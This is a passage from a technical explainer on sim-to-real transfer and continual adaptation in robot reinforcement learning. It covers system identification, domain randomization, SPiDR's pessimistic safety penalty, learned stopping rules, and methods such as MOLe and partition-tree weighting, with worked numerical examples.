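System identification finds values for the simulator's parameters from real measurements, which addresses errors in mass, friction, motor strength and delay. As *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) describes it, the engineer often records movements designed to expose the simulator's errors. An optimisation program then searches for the parameters $\theta$, and optionally a delay $\Delta$, that best reproduce the recordings. With a squared error, the program solves

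$$\min_{\theta,\Delta}\;\sum_t\left\|y_t^{\text{real}}-y_t^{\text{sim}}(\theta,\Delta)\right\|^2$$

where $y_t$ stands for measured outputs such as joint angles or contact forces. If the search leaves out a delay that the real robot has, it may choose too large a mass to explain the late response.

A simulator that fits its test data well can still be wrong under other conditions. For example, a real joint might have 0.5 newton-metres of friction at every speed, and stay still until the motor overcomes that friction, while the simulator only has friction proportional to speed. An engineer who tests the joint at 1 radian per second will choose a coefficient of 0.5, which gives the right friction at that speed. At a tenth of the speed, the simulated friction is ten times too small. A command of 0.3 newton-metres turns the simulated joint at a steady 0.6 radians per second but doesn't move the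 real one. Tests at several speeds would reveal the problem, but no coefficient would match the real friction at all of them.

The most accurate simulator parameters may not be the most useful. Aljalbout and colleagues report that Guzman and colleagues chose parameters by how well the resulting controller performed, and that this worked better than planning with the most likely parameters, possibly because a wrong value can compensate for an effect the simulator lacks. But a value chosen this way for one task may hurt performance on another.

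Some engineers repeat system identification after each round of real tests, so that the data cover the movements the latest policy makes. This also helps if the robot's parameters change slowly with wear, though each set of values describes the robot only as it was when the data were recorded.

### Learning a correction to the simulator

When the simulator's equations have the wrong form, a neural network can supply what is missing. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* describes adding the network's output to the simulator's prediction:

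$$s_{t+1}\approx\hat s_{t+1}+g(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the real next state, $\hat s_{t+1}$ is the simulator's prediction of it, and $g$ is the learned correction, which depends on the current state and command. To train $g$, the engineer starts the simulator from each recorded state, applies the recorded command, and subtracts the predicted next state from the recorded one. The network learns to predict this difference. For the joint above, it could learn the missing friction at low speeds if the recordings include slow movements.

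Aljalbout and colleagues describe several uses of learned corrections. Bauersfeld and colleagues added learned forces and torques to an aerodynamic model for high-speed quadrotor flight. Christiano and colleagues left the simulator unchanged and used a model to convert each simulated command into one that should produce the intended movement on the real arm.

Small errors in the correction can build up, because each prediction starts from the previous one. If the network overestimates the change in velocity by 1 millimetre per second at each step, and there are 50 steps per second, the predicted position is about 2.5 centimetres off after one second and 40 centimetres off after four. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned simulators, lists such compounding errors among the field's persistent problems.

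The correction is also unreliable in states far from its training data, which policies tend to reach during training. The learned simulators of the ANYmal robot, which almost never predicted a fall, are an extreme case because they had no physics engine. A corrected simulator still has a physics engine, so it can represent a fall, but a bad correction could prevent the fall or make it harmless. An engineer can limit the damage by shrinking the correction towards zero in unfamiliar states and by recording new data with each new policy.

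### Randomizing what remains uncertain

Even with a well-fitted simulator, an engineer doesn't know how slippery the next floor will be. Domain randomization can cover such unknowns, and it worked well for OpenAI's robot hand, but its success depends heavily on the ranges over which the simulator's parameters are varied.

The training range may leave out the true value. In the earlier example of a controller with a delay, the fast setting, $k=20$, is stable at every delay from 0 to 40 milliseconds, so training on only those delays gives no reason to reject it. On a machine with a delay of 100 milliseconds, its oscillations grow until something stops them. Recordings from the real system can help here too. Aljalbout and colleagues cite Tiboni and colleagues, who used them to estimate suitable ranges.

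Very wide ranges cause the opposite problem by making the policy too cautious. A wheeled robot can accelerate without slipping at up to $\mu g$, where $\mu$ is the floor's friction coefficient and $g$ is gravity. Suppose slipping is penalised so heavily that the policy has to avoid it in every simulator. If training covers coefficients from 0.5 to 0.7, the robot can accelerate and brake at 4.9 metres per second squared and travel 2 metres from standstill to standstill in 1.3 seconds. If the range starts at 0.1, the limit is about 1 metre per second squared and the same trip takes 2.9 seconds, even on a floor with good grip. A policy with memory could start carefully and speed up, but only once it has evidence of the grip.

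Randomizing a simulator's parameters can't reproduce effects that the simulator doesn't model. If it models only speed-dependent friction, a joint will start moving at the slightest command, whatever friction coefficient the software draws. Widening the range of coefficients would not make the joint stick.

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with a simulated race car. The car was trained with a simplified model of steering and tested in a simulator that also included tyre forces and detailed motor behaviour. Widening the range of the throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not stop the car from breaking its safety limit in the test.

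### A safety limit that holds only in simulation

As and colleagues study policies that must keep a safety cost, separate from the reward, below a limit. The cost might be 1 for every step in which a joint comes too close to the end of its range, and 0 otherwise. Ordinary domain randomization requires the expected cost, averaged over the simulators, to stay within the limit. In a small counterexample from As and colleagues, a policy meets this condition but is still unsafe in reality, even though every simulator is close to the real system.

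The agent chooses once between actions A and B, which leads to one of two permanent outcomes. In the active outcome, it earns a reward of 1 and incurs a safety cost of 1 at every later step. In the idle outcome, both are 0. The example works for a range of error sizes, and here the error is 5 percentage points. Every simulator gives action A a 55% chance of the active outcome and action B a 50% chance. In reality, the chances are 60% and 55%.

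If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the costs of the active outcome add up to $0.9+0.81+\ldots=9$, which exceeds the limit of 4.95.

| Action | Expected cost in every simulator | Expected cost in reality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 × 9 = 4.95 | 0.60 × 9 = 5.40 |
| B | 0.50 × 9 = 4.50 | 0.55 × 9 = 4.95 |

Training selects A because it earns more reward and just meets the limit in simulation. In reality, A exceeds the limit, and only B would have been safe. Weighting the simulators differently doesn't help, because they all contain the same error.

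The violation here is only 9%, and more accurate simulators would make it smaller. But even a close match between simulation and reality doesn't guarantee that the policy will stay within the cost limit. When a higher reward comes with a higher cost, training pushes the policy up to the limit, so any underestimate of the cost puts it over.

One remedy is to set a stricter limit in simulation. A limit of 4.5 would leave only B. When As and colleagues tried this with a real race car, the cost fell, but the car still broke the original limit. When they set the limit to zero, their training method did not find a policy that met it. A stricter limit also does not account for where the simulator is likely to be wrong.

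SPiDR, short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", instead adds a penalty where differently randomized simulators disagree. At each training step, $n$ simulators start from the same state $s$ and take the same action $a$. The penalty depends on how much their predicted next states vary:

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\sum_j\operatorname{Var}\big(s_{1,j},\ldots,s_{n,j}\big)$$

Here $c$ is the original cost, $s_{i,j}$ is component $j$ of the next state in simulator $i$, and $\lambda$ weights the penalty. If the simulators have different tyre grip, for example, they will probably disagree more about a sharp turn at speed than about slow driving in a straight line. The policy can then meet the limit by slowing down for the turn, without being cautious everywhere. In tests on three simulated robots, eight or more simulators were enough to keep the cost within the limit, and using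 up to 32 added little training time.

As and colleagues prove that the real cost stays within the limit if, for every state and action, the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the worst simulator error there. Nobody can verify this condition from simulation alone. To link disagreement among the simulators to error, they assume that the real system behaves much like the average of the simulators, that states stay within a bounded region, and that the predictions always vary to some degree. Even then, their bound on the error includes a term for mismatch that disagreement doesn't capture. If the simulators all omit the same effect, they may agree closely on a wrong prediction.

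In the counterexample, for instance, the simulators are identical, so their predictions vary only because the outcome is random, and they vary by almost the same amount for both actions. The penalty therefore works much like a stricter limit. At a weight of 1.8 the penalty allows only B. Lower weights still allow some use of A, and higher weights rule out both actions.

### SPiDR on real machines

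In tests by As and colleagues, SPiDR kept both a fast remote-controlled car and the four-legged Unitree Go1 within their safety limits. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization clearly exceeded the limits on both machines, although they had met them in simulation. Each policy had five trials on the car and ten on the Go1. The Go1's safety limit applied to the number of time steps in which any joint went beyond 75% of its own limit in either direction.

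The extra caution did little harm to performance in these tasks. On the Go1, reward fell by a similar amount between simulation and reality for both methods. The car did better with SPiDR because the ordinary policies often overshot the target. SPiDR also completed all its trials on the Go1 without a fall, while a rival method, RAMU, followed its commands in only about 12% of trials. As and colleagues point out that RAMU was trained in a single simulator without randomization, which probably explains much of the difference.

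SPiDR is described as safe on first contact with the real machine, but its penalty weight was chosen partly by testing on that machine. The weight started large and was lowered until the measured cost came close to the limit. The early tests are also safe if the initial weight is large enough, but judging what is large enough takes prior knowledge of the simulator's accuracy. The hardware results therefore show that a good weight existed for both machines, but they are weaker evidence that an engineer could pick one in advance.

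### Adapting online, and what experience cannot reveal

A policy that adapts on the machine, as in RMA or OCCAM, doesn't have to suit every simulator at once. This helps when conditions differ between machines or change during use.

However, a robot can only estimate what affects its measurements. When a block slides across a table after a push, friction is the only horizontal force on it. The friction is proportional to the block's weight, so the mass $m$ cancels out:

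$$m\frac{dv}{dt}=-\mu mg\quad\Rightarrow\quad\frac{dv}{dt}=-\mu g$$

The table shows two blocks with a friction coefficient of 0.3, both released at 1 metre per second.

| Mass | Deceleration | Sliding distance | Upward pull needed to lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 kg | 2.9 m/s² | 17 cm | More than 2.0 N |
| 2 kg | 2.9 m/s² | 17 cm | More than 19.6 N |

A robot that watches the slides can learn how fast to release a block so that it stops at a chosen point, but not how hard to pull to lift it, no matter how many slides it watches. Every slide is equally likely under both masses, so a Bayesian update leaves the ratio of the two masses' probabilities unchanged.

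An adaptation module will produce an estimate even when it has no evidence about the mass. If it was trained to minimise squared error on masses spread evenly between 0.2 and 2 kilograms, its best estimate is the average, 1.1 kilograms, which calls for a pull of about 10.8 newtons. That is far too little to lift the heavy block, and it would accelerate the light one upwards at more than four times the acceleration of gravity.

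The robot can find the mass if it also measures the force of its push. In *Physical AI*, Gao and colleagues note that images can leave an object's mass and friction uncertain, and that a small push can reveal how it responds to force. The push needed is $F=m(a+\mu g)$, where $a$ is the block's acceleration. An acceleration of 1 metre per second squared requires about 0.8 newtons for the light block and 7.9 for the heavy one. The robot has already learned the friction coefficient from the slide, so it can calculate the mass from the force and acceleration. To measure the force, it needs a force sensor or a good estimate from its motors.

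Someone therefore has to make sure the robot performs an informative test. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, Liang and colleagues trained exploration policies to identify important parameters on the real robot before it attempted the task. Meta-training can also produce such tests, but only if knowing the result helps the agent earn reward in the training tasks. An agent trained only to push blocks, for example, gets no reward for finding out what they weigh.

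### Mixing in real data

Real recordings contain the right lighting, delays and contact forces even if nobody has worked out how to simulate them. In co-training, the policy learns from simulated and real examples together. If it learns by imitation, the combined loss can be

$$L=\alpha L_{\text{real}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{sim}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on the real examples. Simulation supplies variety, and the real examples tie the policy to the actual machine. Aljalbout and colleagues report that co-training has helped both camera-based manipulation policies and large pretrained robot models.

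Mixing real and simulated data doesn't resolve conflicts between them. Suppose a real motor needs a command of 1.0, while the simulated motor is stronger and needs only 0.8 in the same situation. If the policy can't tell the two settings apart and minimises squared error with $\alpha=0.1$, it will learn a command of 0.82, which is too weak for the real robot. If it can tell them apart, perhaps because the simulated images look artificial, it can learn both commands, but the simulated examples may then do less to improve its behaviour in reality. Niu and colleagues, whom Aljalbout and colleagues cite, penalised simulated experience that differs strongly from the real dynamics. This requires real data from comparable situations, which are often missing.

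Real failures can also show which simulated examples are worth adding. In *Fail2Progress*, by Huang and colleagues, a robot planned its actions using a model that predicted their results. When a prediction failed, the software generated 20 simulated scenes similar to the failure, chose actions for which the model's predictions were uncertain, and retrained the model on what happened. On a simulated task of organising a tabletop, success rose from 11% to 86% over 300 trials. The choice of examples mattered much more than their number, since adding 20 ordinary examples to the original 40,000 raised success to only 13%, and adding 2,000 raised it to 16%.

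On the real robot, the success rate was around 80%, with ten trials for each number of objects. The method helps when the simulator reproduces the failure and the planning model had too little training on such scenes. It doesn't correct failures caused by the reality gap, because the simulated examples would show the wrong result. Performance fell when Huang and colleagues added noise to the robot's 3D measurements, which made the rebuilt scenes less accurate.

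### Stopping when conditions become unfamiliar

If none of these remedies covers the conditions a robot meets, the safest action may be to stop. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, propose stopping when the training data no longer determine what to do. Stopping at every unusual sensor reading would be simpler, but it would cause needless stops because many unusual readings are harmless.

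SeqRejectron learns by imitation. It needs recordings of an expert's states and actions in the training environment, but only of the same expert's states in the new environment. For a car, the second set might come from dashcam videos in a new city, which show what a driver saw but not the steering commands.

In the simplest version, the software keeps every candidate policy that matches all of the expert's recorded actions. It picks one to control the machine and a small group of others as validators. The machine stops as soon as any validator chooses a different action from the controlling policy. For example, if all the demonstrations took place on dry roads, the candidates may choose the same actions on every dry bend but different ones in snow. When their choices differ, the car pulls over because the demonstrations don't show which candidate is right.

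A few validators are enough. If ten policies are drawn at random from the same pool, with nine serving as validators and the tenth standing in for the expert, the tenth has at most a one in ten chance of disagreeing with the controlling policy before any validator does. So in at least nine cases out of ten, the machine stops no later than the step at which it would have departed from this expert. Goel and colleagues then use game theory to show that some way of drawing small groups works against every candidate, on average over the recorded runs.

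The guarantee has two parts. In the training environment, the machine rarely stops. In the new environment, the cost it incurs before stopping is, on average, not much higher than the expert's cost over the same period. With $n$ recordings of each kind and policies that involve no chance, both the stopping rate and the excess cost shrink roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration and the excess cost is a fraction of the highest possible cost of a run. Halving both therefore takes about four times as many recordings. For policies that choose actions partly at random, the general bound improves much more slowly, and halving it can take 32 times as many recordings from the training environment.

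The physics of the new environment can differ in any way, but the method needs an expert who can already perform the task there. The basic guarantee also requires the expert to be one of the candidate policies and to respond to the same state in the same way in both environments. The guarantee weakens as these conditions fail, but it doesn't disappear. Hidden variables can cause problems. For example, if a driver brakes earlier because the road feels slippery, but the recorded state doesn't include grip, all the validators may agree on braking too late.

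The guarantee doesn't ensure that the machine will finish its task. A robot that always stops immediately incurs no excess cost in the new environment but gets nothing done. Goel and colleagues can limit how often the machine stops there only if the new environment is not too different from the old one. Stopping must also be safe, which it isn't for a robot in mid-stride. They also analyse handing control to the expert instead of stopping, and bound the total cost of the run, including the part after the handover. This bound accounts for handovers that come too late for the expert to recover, but the method requires an expert who is ready to take over.

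Whether stopping is worthwhile depends on how much an unfinished task costs compared with a fall. Suppose a robot that never stops completes 70 of 100 deliveries and falls during the other 30. With a stopping rule, it completes 50, stops during 48 and falls during 2. If fetching a stopped robot costs half the value of a delivery, the rule is worthwhile only if a fall costs more than about 1.6 times that value. A fall that damages the robot or injures someone would easily cost more than that, but one that only drops a parcel might not.

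## Continuing to adapt when conditions keep changing

Stopping makes sense in conditions a robot rarely meets, but many changes are part of its normal work. Floors get wet and dry again, batteries age, and loads differ from one trip to the next. An environment is non-stationary if its rules or physics change while the agent is working in it. The agent then has to keep adapting and work out how much of its earlier experience still applies.

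### Kinds of change

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents that adapt through memory. It classifies changes in the environment by what varies, how the change unfolds over time, and how easily the agent can observe it.

The timing of a change determines what an agent should do with old evidence. After a sudden change, such as a locked knee, evidence from before the change may be useless, and the agent should drop it quickly. Gradual change, such as wear in a gear, makes old evidence a little less accurate each day, so the agent should favour recent readings but still average enough of them to reduce noise. When a change recurs, such as a floor that cleaners wet every evening, the agent should keep the old evidence and retrieve it when the same conditions return.

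Some changes are announced, as when an operator tells the robot that its load is now 5 kilograms. The agent has to infer others from rewards or from movements that don't go as expected, and this evidence can be ambiguous. If a robot accelerates more slowly than usual, it may have a heavier load or a weaker battery, and it needs to consider both explanations until it has evidence to distinguish them. Run and Ding want researchers to report these properties separately, because an agent that copes with announced changes may have learned only to respond to the announcements.

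It also matters which part of the task changed. If the goal changes, a record of a successful run becomes a bad example to copy, although it still contains accurate information about the physics.

### Why training on fixed tasks is not enough

In ordinary meta-training, each task stays the same from beginning to end. RL², for example, clears its memory whenever a new task begins, so even the oldest information in its memory during training describes the current task. As a result, the outer loop doesn't train the agent to rely less on old evidence.

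An agent that assumes conditions never change can be slow to adapt when they do. Suppose a floor is either dry or slippery, the agent starts with even odds, and every reading favours the true condition by four to one. If the agent assumes that the floor never changes, 20 readings on a dry floor raise the odds of "dry" to $4^{20}$, or about a trillion to one. When the floor becomes slippery, the agent needs another 20 readings just to get back to even odds.

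If the agent allows a 1% chance at each step that the floor has switched, its odds that the floor is dry level off at about 300 to one on the dry floor. After the switch, it needs only three readings to consider "slippery" more likely. It can never become more certain than 300 to one, even on a floor that never changes, but this is rarely a problem.

A trained network doesn't necessarily follow Bayes' rule this closely, and a policy trained on fixed tasks may still recover from a change. OpenAI's simulated robot hand recovered, but it failed more often after the physics changed than after its memory was erased, so outdated memories appear to have hurt it more than having no memories.

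For this reason, Run and Ding argue that success on new tasks does not show that an agent can cope with change. An agent may do well on every unfamiliar floor that stays the same and still fail when the floor changes halfway through a run. Clearing the agent's memory when conditions change also makes a test easier, because the agent never has to choose between old and new evidence.

Harrison, Sharma and colleagues (2019) noted in *Continuous Meta-Learning without Tasks* that meta-learning methods generally assumed that training data was already divided by task and that the system would handle only one task at a time when in use. They extended these methods to continuous data streams without such divisions. In *Algorithm Design for Online Meta-Learning with Task Boundary Detection*, Sow, Lin and colleagues (2023) added two detectors, one for a switch between tasks and one for a shift in the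 kinds of task that arrive.

### How much history to use

For gradual change, the best length of memory depends on how noisy the readings are and how fast conditions drift. Suppose an agent estimates a quantity, such as the grip of a tyre, by averaging its last $n$ readings. Each reading has random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and the true value rises by $\delta$ per step. Averaging reduces the noise variance to $\sigma^2/n$. But the readings are about $n/2$ steps old on average, so their mean lags the true value by about $\delta n/2$. The expected squared error is therefore

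$$E(n)\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\left(\frac{\delta n}{2}\right)^2$$

The table uses a noise variance of 1 and a drift of 0.01 per step.

| Readings averaged | Error from noise | Error from drift | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Almost 0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.10 |
| 27 | 0.037 | 0.018 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 25 | 25 |

An agent that averages 1,000 readings has 25 times the squared error of one that uses only the latest reading. More experience can therefore make an agent less accurate, even if every reading was accurate when the agent took it.

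Setting the derivative of $E(n)$ to zero gives the best length:

$$n^{*}=\left(\frac{2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

With these numbers, the best length is about 27. It would be about 6 if the drift were ten times faster, and about 126 if it were ten times slower. OCCAM's filter makes a similar trade-off through its setting $Q$, the amount of drift assumed between updates.

No fixed averaging length works well when the value can change suddenly. Suppose the value jumps by 2 and is otherwise constant. Ten steps after the jump, a 27-reading average still contains 17 old readings, and its expected squared error is about 1.6. An agent that noticed the jump and restarted its average would have an error of 0.1. In a long stable period, however, an agent that keeps 1,000 readings does better than either. The agent needs a long memory in stable conditions and a way to shorten it when conditions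 change.

### Early work: learning from one moment to the next

*Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (2018), by Al-Shedivat and colleagues, was an early attempt to train agents for changing conditions. According to the technology site Packt Hub, the paper represents a changing environment as a Markov chain of tasks, in which the current task affects which task is likely to come next. Experience of one task can therefore help the agent prepare for the next. The method adapted MAML to this setting. Competition is a natural test because an opponent that learns keeps changing the task.

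Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, then used even shorter periods. *Robots that learn to adapt* (Nagabandi and Clavera, 2019) describes a six-legged robot that adjusts to changes within milliseconds. The robot adapts a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and command, rather than adapting a policy directly. A planner uses these predictions to choose the robot's movements.

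With this arrangement, the robot gets feedback at every step without any reward, because it can compare each prediction with what happened. At each step, it adapts its starting weights $\theta$ as in MAML, using its prediction error over the last $M$ steps as the loss.

In meta-training, the software takes a stretch of $M+K$ consecutive steps, adapts the weights $\theta$ on the first $M$, and measures the error of the adapted weights $\theta'$ on the next $K$. The outer loop then adjusts $\theta$ to reduce this error. This trains the network to predict the near future from the recent past, and nobody has to mark where one task ends and another begins.

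The researchers meta-trained the robot on several types of ground. They then tested it with a missing leg, on slippery ground and slopes, with a load to pull, and with errors in its estimate of its own position. It adapted well enough to avoid drifting sideways when it was missing a leg and to avoid sliding down when it was on a slope. It also clearly outperformed a model that did not adapt and one that adapted from ordinary weights without meta-training. The second comparison is more informative because it shows that gradient steps alone did not produce the benefit.

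But the robot always restarts from the same $\theta$, so it can't accumulate experience. Nagabandi and Clavera acknowledge that it would do no better on its hundredth encounter with a slope than on its first. Its weights can also move only a short way from $\theta$, which limits how unfamiliar a condition it can handle.

### MOLe: keeping several models and recalling old ones

Nagabandi, Finn and Levine (2018), in *Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning*, tried to remove both limits. Their method, MOLe (meta-learning for online learning), keeps updating the robot's predictive model from one step to the next. It also keeps a separate model for each condition that seems different enough, without being given the number of conditions or when they change.

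At each time step, MOLe does the following:

1. It checks how well each stored model predicts the latest stretch of experience.
2. It calculates a probability that each model describes the current condition, based on that fit and on how often the model has applied before.
3. It updates every model with one gradient step, scaled by that model's probability. A model that probably doesn't apply therefore hardly changes.
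4. It creates a candidate model by adapting the meta-trained starting weights to nearby data, and adds the candidate to the collection if it is more probable than every existing model.
5. The planner uses the model that best fits the latest experience.

The probabilities in step 2 follow from Bayes' rule:

$$P(i\mid x)\propto p_i(x)\,n_i,\qquad P(\text{new}\mid x)\propto p_{\text{new}}(x)\,\alpha$$

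Here $x$ is the latest experience, $p_i(x)$ is the likelihood of $x$ under model $i$, $n_i$ is the expected number of past steps that belong to model $i$, and $\alpha$ sets how readily the method adds models. This prior is called the Chinese restaurant process, after an analogy in which customers tend to join tables that already have many people.

Suppose a model for normal walking accounts for 500 steps and $\alpha$ is 1. MOLe then adds a new model only if it makes the latest experience more than 500 times as probable as the walking model does. Nagabandi and colleagues assume Gaussian prediction errors with a fixed variance $\sigma^2$, so the new model's total squared error must be more than $2\sigma^2\ln 500$, or about $12.4\sigma^2$, below the walking model's. An occasional noisy reading probably won't meet this threshold, but a broken leg will.

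All the tests ran in simulation, on a two-legged running robot called the half-cheetah and a six-legged crawler. The researchers compared MOLe with the earlier approach of always restarting from the meta-trained weights, a single meta-trained model that kept updating, and two models without meta-training.

On hills and basins steeper than any in training, the meta-trained methods performed about equally well, while the models without meta-training did badly. MOLe used only one model for all the slopes, and that model could adapt to both uphill and downhill, which a person might count as separate tasks.

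Motor faults gave a different result. The half-cheetah had trained with one altered motor at a time, but some tests altered all of them at once, for example by reversing every command. When such a fault was constant, the single model that kept updating did well. When conditions alternated, its performance dropped because it fitted the most recent conditions too closely. Restarting from the meta-trained weights avoided that problem, but the model then didn't adapt far enough. MOLe did better than both. With faults that changed every 500 steps, it detected each change and returned to its earlier models.

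The crawler alternated between normal walking and walking with disabled legs. MOLe improved at both as they recurred, but the single model did worse in its second and third periods of normal walking than in its first.

These results are good evidence that separate models help when faults recur and differ clearly from one another. They don't show that MOLe would work as well on hardware, where noise and wear could make one condition look like several. The method also has to check every stored model at every step, so computation grows with the number of models.

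### Which memories still apply

MOLe changes weights, but agents that adapt through memory face the same choice. Run and Ding define a remembered item as valid if using it leads to better decisions under present conditions than ignoring it would. For an item $c$ in the agent's memory $C_t$, they measure this as

$$\nu_t(c)=\mathbb{E}\big[Q_t(C_t)-Q_t(C_t\setminus\{c\})\big]$$

where $Q_t(C_t)$ is shorthand for the expected return of the action the agent chooses with all its memories, and $Q_t(C_t\setminus\{c\})$ for the same quantity without $c$.

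Suppose a delivery robot remembers that corridor A takes 5 minutes and corridor B takes 8. A display in corridor A now forces a detour, so that route takes 12 minutes. If the robot chooses A because of this memory when it would otherwise have chosen B, the trip takes 4 minutes longer. Once the display is gone, the same memory saves 3 minutes. Neither the memory's age nor the success of the trip it records determines how useful it is.

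The definition is useful in experiments where researchers can remove a memory and measure the result. It is less useful to a working agent, because calculating the value requires knowing how well each action would turn out now, which the agent is trying to discover. The agent needs a substitute, such as how well a memory agrees with the latest readings.

Run and Ding also propose testing memory with one case in which old evidence is misleading and another in which it becomes useful again. An agent that uses only recent experience can pass the first test, and one that keeps everything can do well on the second, but neither result shows that the agent can tell valid evidence from outdated evidence.

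### Adaptive Memory: a separate history for each part of the model

Often only part of an environment changes. If one corridor closes, records of the others remain useful. In *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes*, Maity, Modak and Toso (2026) therefore choose how much history to keep for each part separately.

Some studies consider a series of deployments, each with a fixed environment and a known end. In practice, conditions often change between deployments. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe systems that learn while in use. People then analyse the data and revise the system for its next deployment. In digital health, for instance, technology and users' needs can change considerably within a few years, so old data are only partly relevant.

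The algorithm of Maity and colleagues keeps a summary of each past deployment: how often the agent took each action in each state, the total reward it received, and where it ended up. For each state and action, the algorithm estimates the average reward as follows:

1. It calculates a confidence interval from the current deployment's data.
2. It adds the data from the previous deployment and calculates a new interval from the combined data.
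3. It checks whether any single value lies inside all the intervals so far. If so, it adds the next older deployment and repeats the check.
4. When no such value exists, it goes back to the last history that passed and takes the midpoint of the range that those intervals share.

It estimates the probabilities of the next state in a similar way, with a separate choice of history. Then it calculates the best policy for the resulting model.

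The table gives an example with invented rewards. The intervals extend $2/\sqrt{N}$ on either side of the mean, where $N$ is the number of observations. The actual algorithm uses wider intervals, so that it rarely discards good data by chance.

| History | Observations | Mean reward | Interval | Range shared so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current deployment | 25 | 0.10 | −0.30 to 0.50 | −0.30 to 0.50 |
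| Plus the previous one | 100 | 0.15 | −0.05 to 0.35 | −0.05 to 0.35 |
| Plus an older one | 400 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.70 | None |

The algorithm discards the oldest deployment for this reward and settles on 0.15. It may still use that deployment for a different reward that hasn't changed.

Maity and colleagues prove a bound on the agent's average loss, which is how far its return falls short of the best possible return. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the model's entries can change between deployments, and each deployment provides $H$ observations, the long-run bound is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon/H}$ as long as changes are rare enough. Collecting four times as many observations per deployment therefore halves the bound. The agent needs to keep only about $1/\epsilon$ past summaries, or 50 if 2% of the entries can change.

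A simulated test used an environment with 50 states and 4 actions, giving 200 rewards and 200 sets of next-state probabilities. The researchers compared choosing a separate history for each part of the model with choosing one shared history, short enough to suit the part that had changed most recently. Over the last 40 deployments, separate histories reduced the average loss by 28.2% when four rewards and four sets of probabilities changed each time, and by 65.2% when one of each changed. The advantage is larger when fewer parts change, because a single change forces the shared method to discard good data about everything else. Performance with the full history worsened as deployments accumulated, much like that of the 1,000-reading average.

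The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The agent has to know when each deployment ends and what the largest fraction of entries that can change is. Its observations also have to be independent and cover every action in every state. A walking robot meets none of these conditions, since each reading depends on the last and the robot can't safely try every action. The method suits problems with a modest number of distinct states, such as choosing routes or stock levels, though even there the data may not be independent.

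It also always extends its history backwards without gaps, so if last winter's conditions return, it can't use last winter's data without including the summer in between. MOLe can recall an old model directly, but it has no comparable guarantee.

### Partition-tree weighting: when nobody announces the change

If changes can come at any time, an agent could consider every possible way to divide its experience into stable periods. *Partition Tree Weighting* (Veness, White and colleagues, 2012) describes an efficient way to average over many of these divisions. The method repeatedly halves the stream of data. For eight readings, it considers one segment of eight, two of four, four of two, eight of one, and mixtures of these. It weights each division partly by how well a separate learner for each segment would have predicted the data.

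Suppose the readings are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, and each learner starts with no preference between 0 and 1 and updates by Bayes' rule. One learner for the whole stream assigns this sequence a probability of 1 in 630. Two learners, each covering half, assign it $\tfrac15\times\tfrac15$, or 1 in 25. The sequence is therefore about 25 times more probable with a change in the middle, so the average shifts towards the second learner's predictions. The method can still fit a change that doesn't fall on a halving point by using a few extra segments.

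Each new reading belongs to only one segment of each size, so a stream of about a million readings needs around 21 learners at a time. Doubling the stream's length adds one more.

However, each learner has to start fresh, and a neural network with random starting weights learns too slowly for short segments. *Using Partition-Tree Weighting and MAML for Continual and Online Learning* (Koop, Bowling and Johanson, 2026) combines the tree, which handles uncertainty about when conditions changed, with Replay-MAML, a variant of MAML that learns starting weights that let each learner catch up quickly.

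On a classification task in which conditions changed at random without any signal, the combination matched, and sometimes outperformed, a learner that could train beforehand on the true distribution of tasks and was told of every change. This is a demanding comparison, but classification avoids one difficulty of control, because a classifier's answers don't affect which example comes next. A robot that adapts badly may fall and then collect data only about falling. The method also assumes that conditions stay constant between changes, so it would have to approximate steady drift as a series of many small changes.

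### Forgetting old skills

A single network that keeps updating its weights can lose skills it no longer trains on. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls a sharp decline on earlier tasks catastrophic forgetting. One common measure of forgetting is the score on a task just after learning it minus the score at the end of all training. If a robot opens 90% of doors after training on doors but 30% after later training on drawers, its forgetting score for doors is 0.6.

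Forgetting happens because a gradient step reduces the loss only on current data. In the two-task example from the earlier explanation of MAML, the best weight was 0 for one task and 4 for the other. After many steps on the second task, the weight reaches 4, and the loss on the first task is 8. When the agent returns to the first task, it needs five steps to get that loss below 0.5. A saved copy of the old weight would have a loss of 0 immediately.

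In a large network, the early layers often extract features that many tasks use. Training on one task changes those features, so the later layers receive inputs they weren't trained for, and the network gets worse at the other tasks.

Nagabandi and colleagues measured the effect on a simulated crawler that had to walk straight, turn, and sometimes cope with a disabled leg. During the first 500 steps of normal forward walking, the single model that kept updating scored within 10% of MOLe. During the last 500 such steps, its score was 200% lower, which, taken literally, means a positive score became an equally large negative one. The robot was intact and the task was the same, so the updates in between had presumably ruined the skill.

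MOLe was also the tested remedy, since its model for normal walking changed very little while its other models learned. But separate models use memory and computation, and Pan and colleagues argue that storing a model for every task defeats the purpose of continual learning. MOLe uses less of both by adding a model only when the existing ones predict poorly. A fleet operator with enough storage can instead mix old data into each update.

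It is hard to remember old tasks while learning new ones quickly. *Online Fast Adaptation and Knowledge Accumulation (OSAKA)* (2020) tested agents on both, including on tasks unlike those in training, and found that the continual-learning and meta-learning methods of the time failed. It proposed a baseline, Continual-MAML, which adapts from meta-learned starting weights and adds what it has learned to those weights when it detects a change. Continual-MAML worked better than the existing methods, but it stores all its knowledge in one set of starting weights, so later additions could still damage earlier ones.

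### Losing the ability to learn

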